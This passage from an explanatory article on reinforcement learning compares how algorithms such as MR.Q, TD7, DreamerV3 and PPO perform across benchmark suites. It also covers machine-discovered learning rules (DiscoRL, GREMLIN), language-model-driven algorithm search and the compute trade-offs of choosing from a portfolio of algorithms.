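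MR.Q is the stronger candidate for good performance without retuning. Its average score is at least two thirds of the highest in every suite, while DreamerV3's is about half of the highest in Gym. But MR.Q still fails on some tasks, despite its high averages. When learning from images, it and all the other algorithms score 7 or less out of 1,000 on the three humanoid tasks. On Skiing it averages −30,000, far below random play. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that MR.Q isn't equipped for hard exploration.

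The scores don't account for model size. On Atari, DreamerV3 uses 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q, so MR.Q may be the better choice where computation is limited.

The scores in the PPO column probably reflect the default settings more than PPO itself. Fujimoto and colleagues ran PPO with the defaults from Stable Baselines 3, a popular software library, and it scored 402 on Kangaroo and 13 on Enduro. SLM-Lab's PPO, with settings for Atari, scored more than 20 times as much on both games. PPO with the library's defaults is clearly not good enough on every task, but other versions may come closer.

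### Similar robots, different winners

Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the best existing algorithm in one suite failed to repeat its success in another. This happened even between Gym and DeepMind Control, although both use MuJoCo. TD7 beat TD-MPC2 by 1.57 to 1.04 in Gym and lost by 566 to 783 in DeepMind Control. The two suites share several types of body, and the result reversed on each of these:

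| Body | TD7, Gym | TD-MPC2, Gym | TD7, DeepMind Control | TD-MPC2, DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | **3,511** | 2,081 | 87 | **425** |
| Cheetah (running) | **17,433** | 15,078 | 821 | **917** |
| Walker (running) | **6,096** | 3,008 | 804 | **854** |
| Humanoid (running) | **7,428** | 6,071 | 57 | **181** |

None of the eight pairs of confidence intervals overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the runs differed in more than the suite. The DeepMind Control agents trained for half as many steps and repeated every action twice. TD7 kept the settings its designers recommended for Gym, while TD-MPC2 needed a separate version of its code for Gym, where episodes can end early. The reversal could come from the rewards, the number of training steps, the settings or some combination.

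Fujimoto and colleagues provide cleaner evidence by changing one part of MR.Q at a time. MR.Q normally predicts rewards by assigning probabilities to a range of values. Switching to a single prediction trained on squared error raised the average Gym score by 0.10, with an interval that just includes zero, but cut the Atari score by 0.79. Training the encoder to predict only one step ahead, instead of several, raised the Gym score by 0.07 and cut the Atari score by 0.33. A researcher who tested only on Gym might reasonably keep both changes, which would make the agent much worse on Atari.

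The best design can also vary between tasks in the same suite. MR.Q normally sums several rewards before bootstrapping. With one-step targets instead, its score rose from 6,901 to 7,757 on Gym's Ant task but fell from 10,223 to 2,328 on Humanoid.

### Learning rules found by machine

If human designers tend to fit their algorithms to particular benchmarks, a computer might find a more general one by training on many tasks at once. Oh and colleagues took this approach in DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, describes how it works:

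1. A neural network called the teacher reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions.
2. It outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards, replacing the update formula a person would normally write.
3. Many agents learn from the teacher on a collection of games.
4. The system works backwards through the agents' updates to find how to change the teacher so that agents earn more reward.

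Researchers then freeze the teacher and use it to train new agents from scratch. The released version, Disco103, was trained on 103 games, which took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. Luo and Li (2026) report in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* that it can match or beat human-designed policy-gradient methods on Atari, Procgen and Crafter, a survival game. This result concerns average performance on those suites, and later tests show that the advantage doesn't always carry over.

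Gaspard tested Disco103 under very different conditions, with small networks, 4 million training steps and Atari agents that read the console's memory instead of the screen. Gaspard also used DiscoRL's method to train a new teacher, GREMLIN, on 16 games whose rules came from random neural networks. The table shows scores averaged over five agents.

| Task | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
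| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | **−82** |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | **188** |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | **9.2** |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | **297** |
| Q*bert | 282 | **874** | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | **441** | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks. On Breakout, Disco103 scored barely more than an untrained teacher, which scored 1.4. Disco103's lead over DQN on Seaquest was small compared with the variation between agents, but on Q*bert it scored more than twice as much as DQN. These results show that Disco103 isn't best on every task under every set of conditions. They don't contradict DiscoRL's Atari results, which come from larger networks that learned from images for 200 million steps.

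GREMLIN beat its untrained teacher on all six tasks, so learning from random games helped on other tasks. It lost to DQN on all six. On its training games, GREMLIN closed between 88% and 98% of the gap between random play and DQN, depending on the group of games. Gaspard had kept only games that Double DQN could learn, which may have favoured DQN there. We also can't tell from one discovery run how reliably the method works.

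Luo and Li tested Disco103 with cooperating agents, where each agent's partner is also learning. In a navigation task, Disco103 had a lower return than MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, after about 131,000 steps. After 1.05 million steps, its return was 0.09 higher than MAPPO's, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16.

Scores also depended on the partner. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Its agents had learned fixed habits that made them collide with new partners. Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

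A team can also score well when one of its agents has learned little of general use. In the shorter navigation runs, the team's return with Disco103 rose by 1.07 during training. But when Luo and Li paired the trained Disco103 agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the return was 0.12 lower than before either agent trained. So Disco103 transfers to teamwork to some extent, but the evidence doesn't show that it is generally better than MAPPO.

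*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with algorithms written by AI agents. Its system, DiscoGen, gives an agent some datasets to work with and hides others until the agent has finished designing the algorithm. The algorithms often performed worse on the hidden datasets, so testing a discovered algorithm only on the tasks used to find it is likely to exaggerate how general it is.

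### Evolving an algorithm for each task

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) searched for a better algorithm for each task separately. Its system uses a language model to rewrite parts of SAC, PPO or DQN, such as how the critic learns, and keeps the versions that train the best agents. The average return rose on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with a median gain of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN.

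These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues ran the five best candidates three times each and reported the highest-scoring one. If five programs are equally good, the best of their five averages will typically be about 1.2 standard errors above their true level. This could explain small gains such as the 1.4% on Ant, though not the larger ones.

The starting code also mattered. When the search began from stronger public versions of SAC, the median gain on nine tasks was only 2.6%.

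The searches also changed which algorithm was ahead:

| Task | SAC before | PPO before | SAC after | PPO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | **2,475** | 1,920 | 2,781 | **3,526** |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | **4,023** | **5,430** | 4,440 |

Each score comes from three runs, so some of these leads are uncertain, especially PPO's initial lead on Walker2d. Even so, SAC and PPO can each be developed into many different programs, and comparing one version of each is weak evidence of the best that either family can do.

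Some of the improvements carried over to other tasks. Li and colleagues tested each of four evolved SAC programs on eight locomotion tasks other than the one it had evolved on. Three improved the score on six or seven tasks. The fourth, evolved on Walker2d, did so on only two. It changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of steps, whereas one of the programs that carried over well timed its changes by the fraction of training completed, which adapts to runs of any length.

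Almost every search also replaced the squared error in the critic's training with a measure less sensitive to large errors, which makes this change a good candidate for a general improvement. The complete programs support the narrower claim that adapting an algorithm to a task can improve it.

### Choosing from a portfolio

A simpler alternative is to keep a portfolio of existing algorithms and pick one for each task. The most this could gain can be estimated from Fujimoto and colleagues' results, by taking the best score on every task:

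| Suite | Best single algorithm | Best choice for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.57 (TD7) | 1.68 |
| DeepMind Control, sensor readings | 835 (MR.Q) | 857 |
| Atari, choosing between DreamerV3 and MR.Q | 3.74 (DreamerV3) | 4.20 |

These figures are biased upward, because choosing the highest score after the fact favors lucky runs. About 85% of the Atari gain comes from Video Pinball. The gain on DeepMind Control is under 3%, and getting it by testing would require running all five algorithms to the end, which takes five times as much training as running one.

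A portfolio helps more when the alternative is a badly matched algorithm. For example, switching from DreamerV3 to MR.Q on the dog and humanoid tasks would improve results far more than these averages suggest.

Short trials can select an algorithm with less compute than running every candidate in full. If each of five algorithms gets 10% of the compute for a full run and only the leader continues, the total is 5 × 10% + 90%, or 140% of a single run. But a trial may eliminate a slow starter that would have won in the end, such as Disco103 against MAPPO in the navigation task. Wolpert and Macready showed that, without assumptions about the problem, an algorithm's early results on it don't predict its later ones. A portfolio based on trials therefore depends on real tasks being regular enough for early results to be informative.

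Chance makes short trials even less reliable. On a task where a robot arm must pick up and move an object, one of Li and colleagues' evolved programs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three full runs. If an algorithm succeeds in a third of its runs, a single trial will fail two thirds of the time. Five trials would still all fail 13% of the time, and running five trials of each of five algorithms would raise the total computation from 140% to 340% of that needed for a single full run.

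Searching for a new algorithm takes even more compute. Li and colleagues estimate that fully testing 230 candidate programs for one task would take about 1,330 GPU-hours. They reduced this to about 87 by dropping weak candidates after short runs. At that rate, separate searches for all 26 combinations would take about 2,260 GPU-hours. Like any trial, these short runs can eliminate algorithms that start slowly, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

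Predicting the best algorithm from a task's properties, as JumpStart's recommender does for recorded data, would avoid most of these trials. But it can be hard to judge which tasks are similar. TD7 won on Gym's Hopper but scored 87 on DeepMind Control's version, where TD-MPC2 scored 425, so a portfolio that relied on the Gym result would have chosen the weaker algorithm.

A portfolio could also combine algorithms within a single agent, as Anderson (2020) explored for GVGAI in a PhD thesis on ensembles of decision systems. Either way, someone has to maintain and tune every algorithm in the portfolio. Fujimoto and colleagues note that Rainbow and TD3 differ on more of their standard settings than they share, and that their learning rates differ by a factor of 16. When trials are expensive, as on a physical robot, a general-purpose algorithm that is slightly worse on average may therefore be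 the better choice.
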